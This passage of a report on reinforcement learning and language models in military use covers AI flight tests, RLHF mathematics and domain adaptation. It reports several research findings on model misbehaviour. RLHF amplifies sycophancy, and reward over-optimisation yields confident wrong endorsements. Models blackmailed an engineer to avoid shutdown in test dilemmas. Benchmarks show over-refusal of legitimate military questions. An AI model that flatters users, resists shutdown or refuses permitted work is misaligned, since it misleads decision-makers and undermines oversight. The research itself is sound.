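"Goal" is a convenient description of what a policy does. The prediction it supports, that the CoinRun character will run past the coin, can be tested without settling what goes on inside the network. To avoid reading goals into a network that has none, the researchers formally count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the policy earns little reward and its behaviour is better explained as the pursuit of some other reward than as the output of a program with no aim. They also tested whether the character was heading right or heading for the wall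 at the end, and the results favoured "right". *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must be able to carry out the intended task in the new setting, which excludes cases where it merely lacks the skill.

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. But the researchers knew what to vary because they had created the problem themselves. In a related maze game, they placed the reward at random within a region around one corner, and the policy kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. *CoinRun* (2023) explores a different remedy, in which the system learns several possible rewards that all fit its training, so the ambiguity is at least visible.

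No public account of a flight test describes this failure. That is only mildly reassuring, because most of these tests were short engagements against one opponent, which gave a system pursuing a substitute goal few chances to behave differently from one pursuing the intended goal.

### When the simulator is wrong

The gap between simulator and reality is a form of distribution shift. Its cause is unusual because the developers build the training world themselves, and the policy is not trained on anything they leave out. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, gives the example of a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast.

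Lockheed's dogfight simulator modelled the flight of an F-16 very accurately, but it also gave the policy the opponent's exact position and speed. A pilot has to work these out from radar, eyesight and messages from other aircraft, any of which may be late or wrong. Training that never includes bad measurements doesn't teach a policy to be cautious about them.

The gap can also come from differences in hardware that nobody would think of as part of the simulation. When Pope and colleagues ran the same networks on a different type of graphics processor, the outputs changed by around one part in a million. At fifty decisions a second, these differences built up until the aircraft flew a different path, which sometimes turned a win into a loss or a loss into a win. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, and retrained all its policies with the state cut to six decimal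 places and the actions to two, so that small differences would usually disappear.

Developers can make the simulator more accurate, but this is slow, and some errors always remain. They can also use *domain randomisation*, which trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, with properties such as the wind, the aircraft's weight or the missile's speed drawn at random. Training maximises the average score over all the versions. Developers hope that real conditions will fall within the range of the simulated ones, so that the real world is like one more version of the simulator.

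This makes a policy more robust, but it can also lead the policy to choose the worse action in some conditions. If the escort drone's chance of success varies evenly between 60% and 80% across the versions, staying with the transport still scores 98 on average when the task is worth 40, so the policy will stay. In a real mission with a 60% chance, however, staying scores only 84, while leaving would have scored 95. A policy can do better only if something in the state, such as the number of enemy aircraft nearby, indicates which version it is in. Randomisation also covers only what the developers thought to vary. The CoinRun levels already differed a great deal, but the one feature that mattered stayed the same in all of them.

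### What the dogfights and missile tests measured

The best-known early evidence of RL's ability in air combat comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran in August 2020. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that an AI agent from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, beat seven other companies' agents and then an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. Lockheed's agent came second and also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. The trials surprised many people and showed that RL could fly better than humans under the rules of that simulator.

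But the rules helped the agents. Aviation Today (2020) reported that Heron's agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. An agent also scored damage by keeping its nose pointed at the opponent from the right distance, without having to fire simulated bullets. The programme's manager called it a "limited environment".

DARPA then put agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the team met no major problems in the first flights, in December 2022, but found some differences from the simulator's results. The team did not publish what the differences were or how large they were.

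In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the programme changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from a collision. Safety pilots in the X-62A had a switch to disengage the AI but never had to use it during the dogfights.

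That is a good record, but the pilots were not the only protection. The Air Current describes an older automatic system that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Kohler's statement is about the pilots' switch and doesn't include how often the automatic system stepped in. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said every test had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. He credited the automatic limits for this, while calling the AI agents "completely unproven". The flights therefore show that a well-protected aircraft can carry an unproven policy safely, but not how safe the policy would be without those protections.

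In the risk formula, such limits bring c close to 1 for failures like overstressing the airframe. They would not stop the drone from abandoning its transport, because it can do so in smooth, level flight.

Outsiders cannot judge how well the AI agents fought in DARPA's dogfighting tests. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials withheld the win-loss ratio for national security reasons. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, also said that aircraft controlled by machine learning had no path to flight certification.

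The Have Remy project of 2025 studied the simulator gap, according to a detailed account in the magazine Aerospace America. Lockheed built dozens of agents for evading missiles and trained them in simple, randomised simulations. The best moved on to two increasingly detailed simulators, and in the second, test pilots watched them from a cockpit. At least five agents reached the X-62A, which made about half a dozen flights in the autumn. The crew took off by hand, picked an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and gave the agent control to evade a simulated missile. They took over again once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety limits.

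Selecting agents in stages makes sense because an agent that does well by exploiting an error in one simulator is less likely to find the same error in the next. But it also means the flights tested only a few hand-picked agents, so they provide little evidence about how often this kind of training produces a bad one. A military that planned to retrain its aircraft every few weeks would want to know that.

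The agents mostly made moves that pilots expected, such as rolling over and pulling or weaving from side to side. But one agent that needed to turn left banked right and pushed, which left the crew floating out of their seats in a long turn followed by a dive. This may have been a good evasive move that people avoid because it is unpleasant. Or the reward may not have accounted for the crew's comfort, or the move may have exploited a flaw in the simulator. Only the first explanation would be welcome in combat, and one flight isn't enough to tell which is right.

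Participants told Aerospace America that they wanted to know whether behaviour the agents learned in simple simulators would carry over to a real jet, and all of them agreed that it did. They did not judge the agents on escaping every missile, since escape was impossible in some scenarios. The participants' judgement deserves weight because they were in the aircraft, but they were assessing their own project and gave no measure of how closely the real flights matched the simulated ones.

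### The flights of 2026

The main weakness of these tests was that the agents received better information than a pilot would. In July 2026 Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and DARPA programme manager, told Aerospace America that agents on the X-62A had worked with "perfect" information and simulations rather than live sensors. His description applies even to the 2023 dogfights, in which the opposing aircraft was real.

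The Air Force announced one exception a few weeks after he spoke. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) describes the Have Heat tests of April 2026, in which the X-62A carried an infrared sensor and an AI agent used the sensor's live data to intercept a real T-38 jet. The agent flew 27 intercepts in eight flights. A parallel experiment tested new software constraints meant to keep agents within limits set by the operator.

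Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful, but neither it nor DefenseScoop gives the number of attempts. Even if there were only 27 attempts, all of them successful and independent, the result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. DefenseScoop also doesn't specify whether the agent was trained with RL. Have Heat is therefore good evidence that an agent can fly on real sensor data, but weak evidence about how reliably a learned policy does so.

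DARPA's current programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), aims to close more of the gap. Its programme page, DARPA's *AIR*, lists problems that research had "previously avoided", including real sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions, uncertain knowledge and deception. AIR uses ordinary F-16s instead of the X-62A, so its agents have the same sensors and communications as the rest of the fleet. The F-16s are fitted with a kit that lets AI fly them.

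DARPA (2026) announced AIR's flight testing on 16 July. A test pilot took off, handed control to the AI and later took it back to land. So far DARPA has published no measure of how well an agent fought. It plans to move from dogfights to longer-range engagements, then to two aircraft against two and finally four against four, and to add electronic warfare at some point. In the announcement, Valpiani conceded that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. Aviation Week's September article *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes combat beyond visual range as the next step, now that AI routinely flies mock dogfights at close range.

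European companies reached longer ranges earlier. Osborne, in *Helsing And Saab-Developed Artificial Intelligence Flies Gripen*, confirms that RL produced the Centaur software that flew a Gripen E fighter in 2025. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that on the third flight Centaur faced a real, crewed Gripen D and took target data from the Gripen E's own sensors. A radar aircraft supplied further data, and in some runs the testers switched off the data from command and control to see how Centaur would cope. Because the agent might have relied on that data, this tests robustness better than another win in perfect conditions would. Centaur cued the pilot to fire simulated weapons. Neither Helsing nor Saab published scores.

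In November 2026 Saab revealed that it had also flown its own agents on the Gripen E. *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that an agent controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios, and *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (Halldale) reports that the agents trained in simulation. *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026) says they use "various AI techniques", so it isn't clear how much of their behaviour comes from RL.

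Helsing, meanwhile, is preparing Centaur for the CA-1 Europa, an aircraft with no pilot to take over. n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026) reports the company's announcement that Centaur had repeatedly beaten real pilots in simulated fights. The CA-1 is not due to make its first flight until 2027, so these wins, like AlphaDogfight's, are evidence from simulation, though for a newer agent and a different aircraft.

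The flights show that policies trained in simulators can fly real fighters, and since 2025 some have done so with real sensors. Nobody outside the programmes knows p, the rate at which such a policy fails, for any combat task.

### Do the problems grow with the task?

In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the Pentagon, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) argue that RL's difficulties grow as its uses broaden. A broad use, as they mean it, is a large process with many steps that leads to a few important decisions by a commander. They expect such uses to need larger simulators, to need more training data than the Pentagon can supply, and to make the training harder to define precisely. They also doubt that people will trust decisions in processes too large for them to evaluate. They found published solutions to many of these problems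 separately, but none that dealt with all of them at once. They recommend starting with small, narrow problems.

RAND based this on scenarios and a workshop that identified challenges and ways to reduce them, so it is organised judgement rather than measurement. Simple arithmetic supports it. If each aircraft has ten options at a given moment, four aircraft have 10,000 combinations and forty have 10⁴⁰. Training doesn't have to cover every combination, because a good policy can generalise from similar cases, but the simulator must still represent the important combinations correctly.

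The reward also gets harder to write. The escort drone's reward covered two things, the drone's survival and its task, so it needed one exchange rate. A reward for plans that balance ten things, such as casualties, ground, fuel and harm to civilians, needs nine, and commanders may want to change them during a campaign.

Checking the simulator may be a more serious problem. Engineers can fly a real F-16, as they did in 2022, and correct the simulated one wherever it doesn't match, but they can't rerun a war to check whether a real enemy would surrender or escalate when the simulated one does. A dogfight in the AlphaDogfight simulator also lasted five minutes at most and usually had a clear winner, whereas a campaign takes months and people may still dispute its result years later.

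Later work fits RAND's argument but is not a strong test of it. AI for air combat has advanced roughly as the study recommended, from simulated dogfights to real ones and then to longer ranges with real sensors, and each step has taken a year or more. Valpiani expects the move from one aircraft to two on each side to add "a whole extra degree of complexity", and *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* still lists three-dimensional fights and larger formations as future work. However, these advances also show that a difficulty that looked general in 2024 can be overcome in a particular field when the simulators and test flights are funded, as in AIR, where DARPA has invested more than $132 million.

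There is much less evidence about RL for command decisions. RAND's *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* tested RL on highly simplified missions to suppress air defences and found both promise and significant challenges. The Army war game produced plans that its researchers considered acceptable, but only in a simulated operation. There is still no public evidence of an RL policy making command decisions in a real headquarters.

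With Maven's language models and Agent Network, AI is taking on broad tasks, though the models doing them learned mostly from text. RAND may therefore have been wrong to expect that people's reluctance to rely on systems they couldn't evaluate would keep AI in narrower roles.

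## What does training on human feedback change?

The language models in Maven learned mostly from text, but a later stage of training, RLHF, shaped how they answer questions. RLHF makes a model far more useful, but it also pushes the model towards answers that people like, and people can like an answer because it sounds certain or agrees with them. Developers also use RLHF to teach models to decline some requests, which is a problem for armed forces because much of their ordinary work concerns violence.

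### From people's choices to a reward

In RLHF, human raters choose between pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and developers adjust it until the scores predict the choices as well as possible, usually with this formula:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

P(A over B) is the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. The function σ turns any difference in score into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and the chance gets closer to 100% as A's score rises above B's. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true. Raters who can't check a claim about an enemy brigade have to judge the answer by something else, such as its style, and the reward model learns to score answers the same way.

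In the last step, RL adjusts the original model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for straying from where it started. Training maximises

E[r(y)] − λ × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, y is an answer, and E is the average over π's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over π's answers, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty weight λ sets how much extra reward it takes to justify a change. Developers need the penalty because they fitted the reward model to ordinary answers, so its scores are unreliable for very different text.

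This problem has an exact solution, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses to study the effects of training. The new probability of each answer is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ), so training raises or lowers an answer's probability according to its score but never eliminates the answer entirely.

Suppose a model can write two summaries of the same intelligence. One states that an enemy brigade is preparing to attack. The other states that it probably is and lists what analysts don't know. If raters prefer the confident summary 70% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If the original model wrote the two equally often and the penalty weight is 0.5, the odds of the confident summary after training are e^(0.85/0.5), or about 5.4 to 1, which means the model writes it about 84% of the time.

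| Penalty weight λ | Share of confident summaries after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 97% |

When the penalty has a weight of 1, the model matches the raters' split, and at lower weights it exaggerates that split. The penalty keeps the share of confident summaries below 100%. If the hedged summary's reward is set at zero and the weight is 0.5, a model that always wrote the confident summary would get a reward of 0.85 and a penalty of 0.35, for a total of 0.50. A model that wrote it 84% of the time would get a smaller reward of 0.72 but a penalty of only 0.13, for a total of 0.59. These totals do not depend on whether the brigade is about to attack.

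### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse its user's beliefs even when they are false. RLHF increases it when the reward model scores answers that agree with a user's mistake higher than answers that correct it, and Shapira and colleagues tested how often that happens. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, either as a suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or as a challenge to an answer the model had already given. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

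Shapira and colleagues had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the final answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and more truthful on the rest. A user has no way of telling which kind of question they have asked. The researchers also found that a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before it.

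These were open reward models, unlike the private ones behind ChatGPT or Grok, so the 30–40% figure may not hold for the models that armed forces use. But commercial models have shown the same fault. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Goodfire, a company that develops tools for looking inside models, points out that OpenAI had tested the update but learned of the problem only from users' reports. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that the training had given too much weight to short-term signs of users' preferences.

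A staff officer who wants to cross a river at the northern bridge might ask a model to assess the plan, adding that the enemy's reserve is probably too far away to interfere. If the officer is wrong, a sycophantic model may agree anyway. This is worse than a random error of the same size, because the officer, who would normally catch the error, already believes it. In the risk formula, c, the share of failures caught, is lowest for these mistakes. If a colleague who prefers the southern ford asked the same model, it could support that plan just as strongly, since the bias favours whoever is asking and not any particular plan.

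The officer could leave out the remark about the reserve, which would help, but a question can reveal a preference even when it states no belief, as in "Why will the northern crossing succeed?" In the tests, challenging an answer with "Are you sure?" also produced bias towards agreement, slightly more than suggesting a wrong answer did, so an officer who challenges a sound warning may lead the model to withdraw it.

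Sycophancy depends partly on how uncertain the original model was. If it would have endorsed the officer's mistake 50% of the time, training with a reward gap of 0.85 and a penalty weight of 0.5 raises that to 84%. If it would have done so 1% of the time, the same training raises that only to about 5%. A trained model is therefore likely to keep correcting mistakes about well-known facts, such as the range of a common howitzer, but to agree more often with mistaken views on uncertain judgements, for which a commander most needs a second opinion.

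Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that sycophancy gets worse when the people who write the questions also rate the answers, because such raters reward answers that share their misconceptions. If the researchers are right, a defence ministry that asked its officers to rate answers to their own questions could train the officers' mistakes into the model.

Developers can reduce sycophancy. One method subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues proved that a penalty of the right size stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. The method needs software that reliably detects agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a plan only through its selection of facts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner,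 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the faults and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained. Sycophancy is therefore an avoidable result of RLHF, at least where developers can measure it.

### Overconfidence and over-optimisation

The brigade example shows how RLHF could make a model overconfident, but only if raters prefer confident wording more often than the facts justify. The 70% was an assumption, and the true figure presumably depends on the raters. An experienced intelligence analyst might prefer the hedged summary. Models can also be overconfident without RLHF. The Air Force's experimental target recogniser, which produced no prose, was confidently wrong. There is better evidence for overconfidence that comes with sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues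 cite studies of mathematical proofs in which models accepted a user's false claim and then gave a confident but incorrect argument for it.

The model's overconfidence would mislead even an officer who hadn't revealed a preference. If the model writes that the enemy reserve "cannot" reach the bridge before dawn, when the intelligence supports only "probably cannot", the officer may see no reason to hold a company back in case it does. An officer who already favours the plan has even less reason to question that certainty.

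*Over-optimisation* happens when training pushes so hard for a high score that it finds the answers whose scores are wrong. The reward model can be right about most answers and still cause this. Suppose the northern crossing is a bad plan. Half of the original model's answers warn against it and score 1, and 49% simply endorse it and score 0. The remaining 1% endorse it in a polished assessment full of correct doctrinal terms, which the reward model mistakenly scores at 3. The exact solution gives these results:

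| Penalty weight λ | Warns against the plan | Simply endorses it | Endorses it in a polished assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 6% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 0% | 98% |

Training improved the model at first, but further training left it worse than when it started, even though the reward model never changed. Shapira and colleagues describe the same kind of reversal in theory, which occurs when a few wrong answers with very high scores outweigh many correct ones. Their main analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and they concede that over-optimisation in real systems could alter its predictions.

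Over-optimisation can also happen without further training. A planning tool that wrote 50 assessments and displayed only the one with the highest score would favour answers that the reward model overrates. The officer with the northern plan would get an endorsement that is wrong about the river but does well on everything a busy reader can judge quickly, such as format and vocabulary.

### Refusals

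A model can also fail by refusing to answer. Developers train models to decline requests that could help somebody do harm, but a model usually can't tell who is asking. A question about how an armed group lays roadside bombs may come from a bomber or from the engineer who has to clear the road.

Two benchmarks from 2026 give very different refusal rates. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn rules from US military documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions, and checked each question by hand. One question is when an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians may go ahead. The correct answer is only if the harm is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions. None of the 21 models they tested refused more than 1.7% of the questions.

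The other measurement comes from *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of EdgeRunner AI. The company makes language models for armed forces, so it has a commercial interest in showing that general models refuse too much. US Army veterans wrote 221 legitimate questions of the kind that soldiers commonly ask and models were likely to refuse. Across 31 general-purpose models, refusal rates ranged from 25.8% to 98.2%. The table shows some of the results. "Deflected" means that the model changed the subject or gave only a general reply, and most of the remaining responses were blank.

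| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 6.5% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 3.0% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 12.8% | 45.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 12.8% | 45.1% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 0.0% | 98.2% |

The two results are compatible because Johns and colleagues removed violent wording from their questions to avoid triggering refusals, while the veterans chose questions that would probably trigger them. Neither set represents an ordinary day's work at a headquarters. If one question in 50 there resembled the veterans', and a model refused 95% of those, they would add about two refusals to every hundred questions. EdgeRunner keeps its questions private for security reasons, although US military personnel and civil servants can ask to audit them. It tested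 versions of the models sold to the public, most of which now have successors, and the versions on military networks may behave differently.

The user notices a flat refusal at once, so c is close to 1 and the harm is mostly delay. Delay can still be serious, because the refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to come on questions such as when troops may open fire or how they should treat detainees. A deflection is easier to miss, since a vague paragraph can pass for an answer. But wrong answers may be the larger problem. On the same benchmark, even the best models chose the wrong rule in nearly 5% of cases, and the weakest did so in about 19%.

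If a model refuses to help with an officer's favoured plan, the officer can also ask another model. GenAI.mil offers three, and the one that answers may be the most compliant rather than the most accurate.

### Who decides a model's limits?

The best-known dispute over such limits, between Anthropic and the Pentagon, is about contracts. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion. Anthropic refused in February. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, cancelled its contracts and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according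 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The government argues that the department has to be able to rely on its tools in war, and that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument two to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the designation and held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Both judges in the majority had worried about the technology at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one as saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and the other as calling it "a fundamental black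 box".

Anthropic argues that the Department of War violated its constitutional rights by punishing it for refusing to drop its safety limits, and that the evidence didn't support the designation. It also pointed out that the department contradicted itself by banning contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice by the company and called the decision "a spectacular overreach". A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

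In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation under a different law, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case. It argued that the appeals panel's ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. That month Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

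A commander has good reason to avoid a tool that its maker might restrict during an operation, and a company has good reason not to sell a model for work it thinks the model can't do reliably. But the black-box objection applies just as well to the models that replaced Claude, which other companies trained and can also change. A contract for any lawful use lets the department put any lawful request to a model, but it doesn't change how the model responds. GPT 5.2 refused 95% of the veterans' questions, and its developer, OpenAI, is one of the companies the Pentagon cleared for its most sensitive networks.

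### Do trained values carry over to new settings?

Training has to make the limits on a model's behaviour hold in situations the developers didn't foresee, whoever sets those limits. Anthropic found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of Claude 4's bad behaviour to a gap in its training. Nearly all the RLHF data meant to make it behave well came from chats, and what it learned there didn't carry over well to using tools as an agent.

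Training on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in dilemmas like those in the test cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the model was acting as it did, the rate fell to about 3%. But this kind of training didn't improve the results of separate, broader audits, so it made the test less useful for finding the problem without doing much to solve it.

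A less direct method worked better. The researchers trained the model, without tools, to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. This improved test results as much as the direct method did with one twenty-eighth of the data, and it did better on the broader audit. Separately, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such documents lasted through later RL.

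Kutasov and colleagues worked for Anthropic and mostly used its small and medium-sized models. They accept that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. Evidence from newer models is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also from Anthropic, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's claim that values often don't carry over is compatible with the earlier experiments, which showed that they can when developers choose the right training data.

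Neither source tested a military setting, and further training on military data could weaken these values again. The Pentagon is nevertheless making the same move from chat to tools, going from chatbots on GenAI.mil to Agent Network. A model's good behaviour as a chatbot is weak evidence of how it would act when choosing on its own which intelligence to bring to a commander.

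## What carries over when a general model is adapted to military tasks?

An adapted model keeps most of what the original model learned, including its faults, and the extra training can also change behaviour unrelated to the new task. Training on military data improves a model's military knowledge, but its effect on the rest of the model's behaviour is largely unknown because there seem to be no published tests of it.

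### Two ways to adapt a model

Developers can fine-tune a model on military data, which changes the numbers inside it, or leave it unchanged and use *retrieval*, in which software searches a library for passages relevant to each question and gives them to the model with the question. With retrieval, a unit can replace an outdated manual without retraining the model, keep secret files outside the model, and check an answer against the passage it cites. But retrieval doesn't change the model, so if it tended to misread tables before, it still does. Developers often combine the two methods.

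Both suit armed forces because military data are scarce and often secret. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,119 public US military and government documents and had about 107 million tokens left after removing duplicates and poor text. Developers of general models use trillions of tokens, more than ten thousand times as many. A general model can already write and follow instructions, so the military data are needed only for what is specific to armed forces.

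The researchers, from Korea University and the defence company Hanwha Systems, started with a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it first on the documents, then on 255,000 questions and answers that other models had written from doctrine and defence news, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. They mixed in general material at each stage so that the model wouldn't lose its everyday skills. The table shows its scores on questions from passages they had kept out of training.

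| Model | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before adaptation | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| After training on documents | 78.5 | 60.7 |
| After questions and answers | 85.1 | 63.5 |
| After better and worse answers | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, not adapted | 78.1 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5, not adapted | 92.2 | 72.3 |

The 14-point gain in multiple choice overstates the effect of the military data, because the starting model had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The ordinary chat version of Qwen3-8B scored 77.3, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about nine points. The adapted model still beat a model nearly four times as large. GPT-5 beat them all without any adaptation, but it may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to discard questions with doubtful answers.

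FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues report a stronger result in *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025). Their company, EdgeRunner AI, took a small model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download and fine-tuned it on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites. They compared it with GPT-5 on four sets of military questions, at three levels of reasoning effort. The small model did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons, GPT-5 did significantly better in two, and the other seven were ties.

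A tie on a small test is weak evidence that two models perform equally well. On the 142 questions about cyber operations, at medium effort, the small model made an estimated 39% more errors than GPT-5, with a standard error of 56 percentage points, so it could be about as accurate as GPT-5 or much less accurate. Software similar to that used to write the training records also helped write three of the four test sets. This probably favours the fine-tuned model, even though army officers vetted the questions.

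### What theory says about the transfer

Adaptation works only if the old data resemble the new. A standard result in *domain adaptation*, the theory of moving a model from one body of data to another, makes this precise. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published it in 2010 for classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. In words, the error on the new task is at most the error on the old one, plus a measure of how far the data differ, plus a term for how well any one classifier can fit both. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) writes it like this:

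ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the classifier, S is the source data (say, civilian pictures) and T is the target data (military pictures). ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on each. The other two terms are

d(S, T) = max |P_S(h₁ ≠ h₂) − P_T(h₁ ≠ h₂)|

λ = min [ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′)]

Two classifiers of the same type can disagree at different rates on civilian and military pictures, and d is the largest difference between those rates over all pairs. Some works, such as *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), define d as twice this and halve it in the bound. The last term, λ, is the combined error of h*, the single classifier that does best on both kinds of picture.

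Suppose one lorry detector relies on outline and another on colour. They disagree on 3% of civilian pictures but on 25% of military ones, where the lorries are camouflaged. If no other pair of detectors shows a larger change in disagreement, d is 22 points. If the detector in use makes 5% errors on civilian pictures and λ is 4%, its error on military pictures is at most 5 + 22 + 4 = 31%, and may well be lower.

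The bound holds because h can be wrong on military pictures only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most d more often on military pictures than on civilian ones, and on civilian pictures they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding d to the error rates of h* on both kinds of pictures and of h on civilian pictures gives the bound.

More training on civilian pictures can lower only the first term. An army can estimate d from unlabelled pictures, which it usually has plenty of, but it needs labels to estimate λ. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David and colleagues' warning that if λ is large, "there is no classifier that performs well on both". λ is large when the same input needs different answers in civilian and military use. In everyday English, "suppressing" and "neutralising" an enemy mean much the same, but in US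 doctrine suppressing is temporary and neutralising puts the enemy out of action. A language model can often tell from the surrounding text which sense applies, which keeps λ down, but a detector that sees a pickup truck from above has less context to use.

For foundation models, the bound is more useful for thinking about the risk than for calculating it. These models are so flexible that two versions could agree on nearly all civilian data and disagree on nearly all military data, which pushes d towards 1 and the ceiling on military error above 100%. Fine-tuning also changes the problem, because developers with labelled military examples can measure the military error directly. Their measurement holds only for the kinds of examples they have, and few of those are likely to reflect the conditions of a future war.

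### What stays in the model

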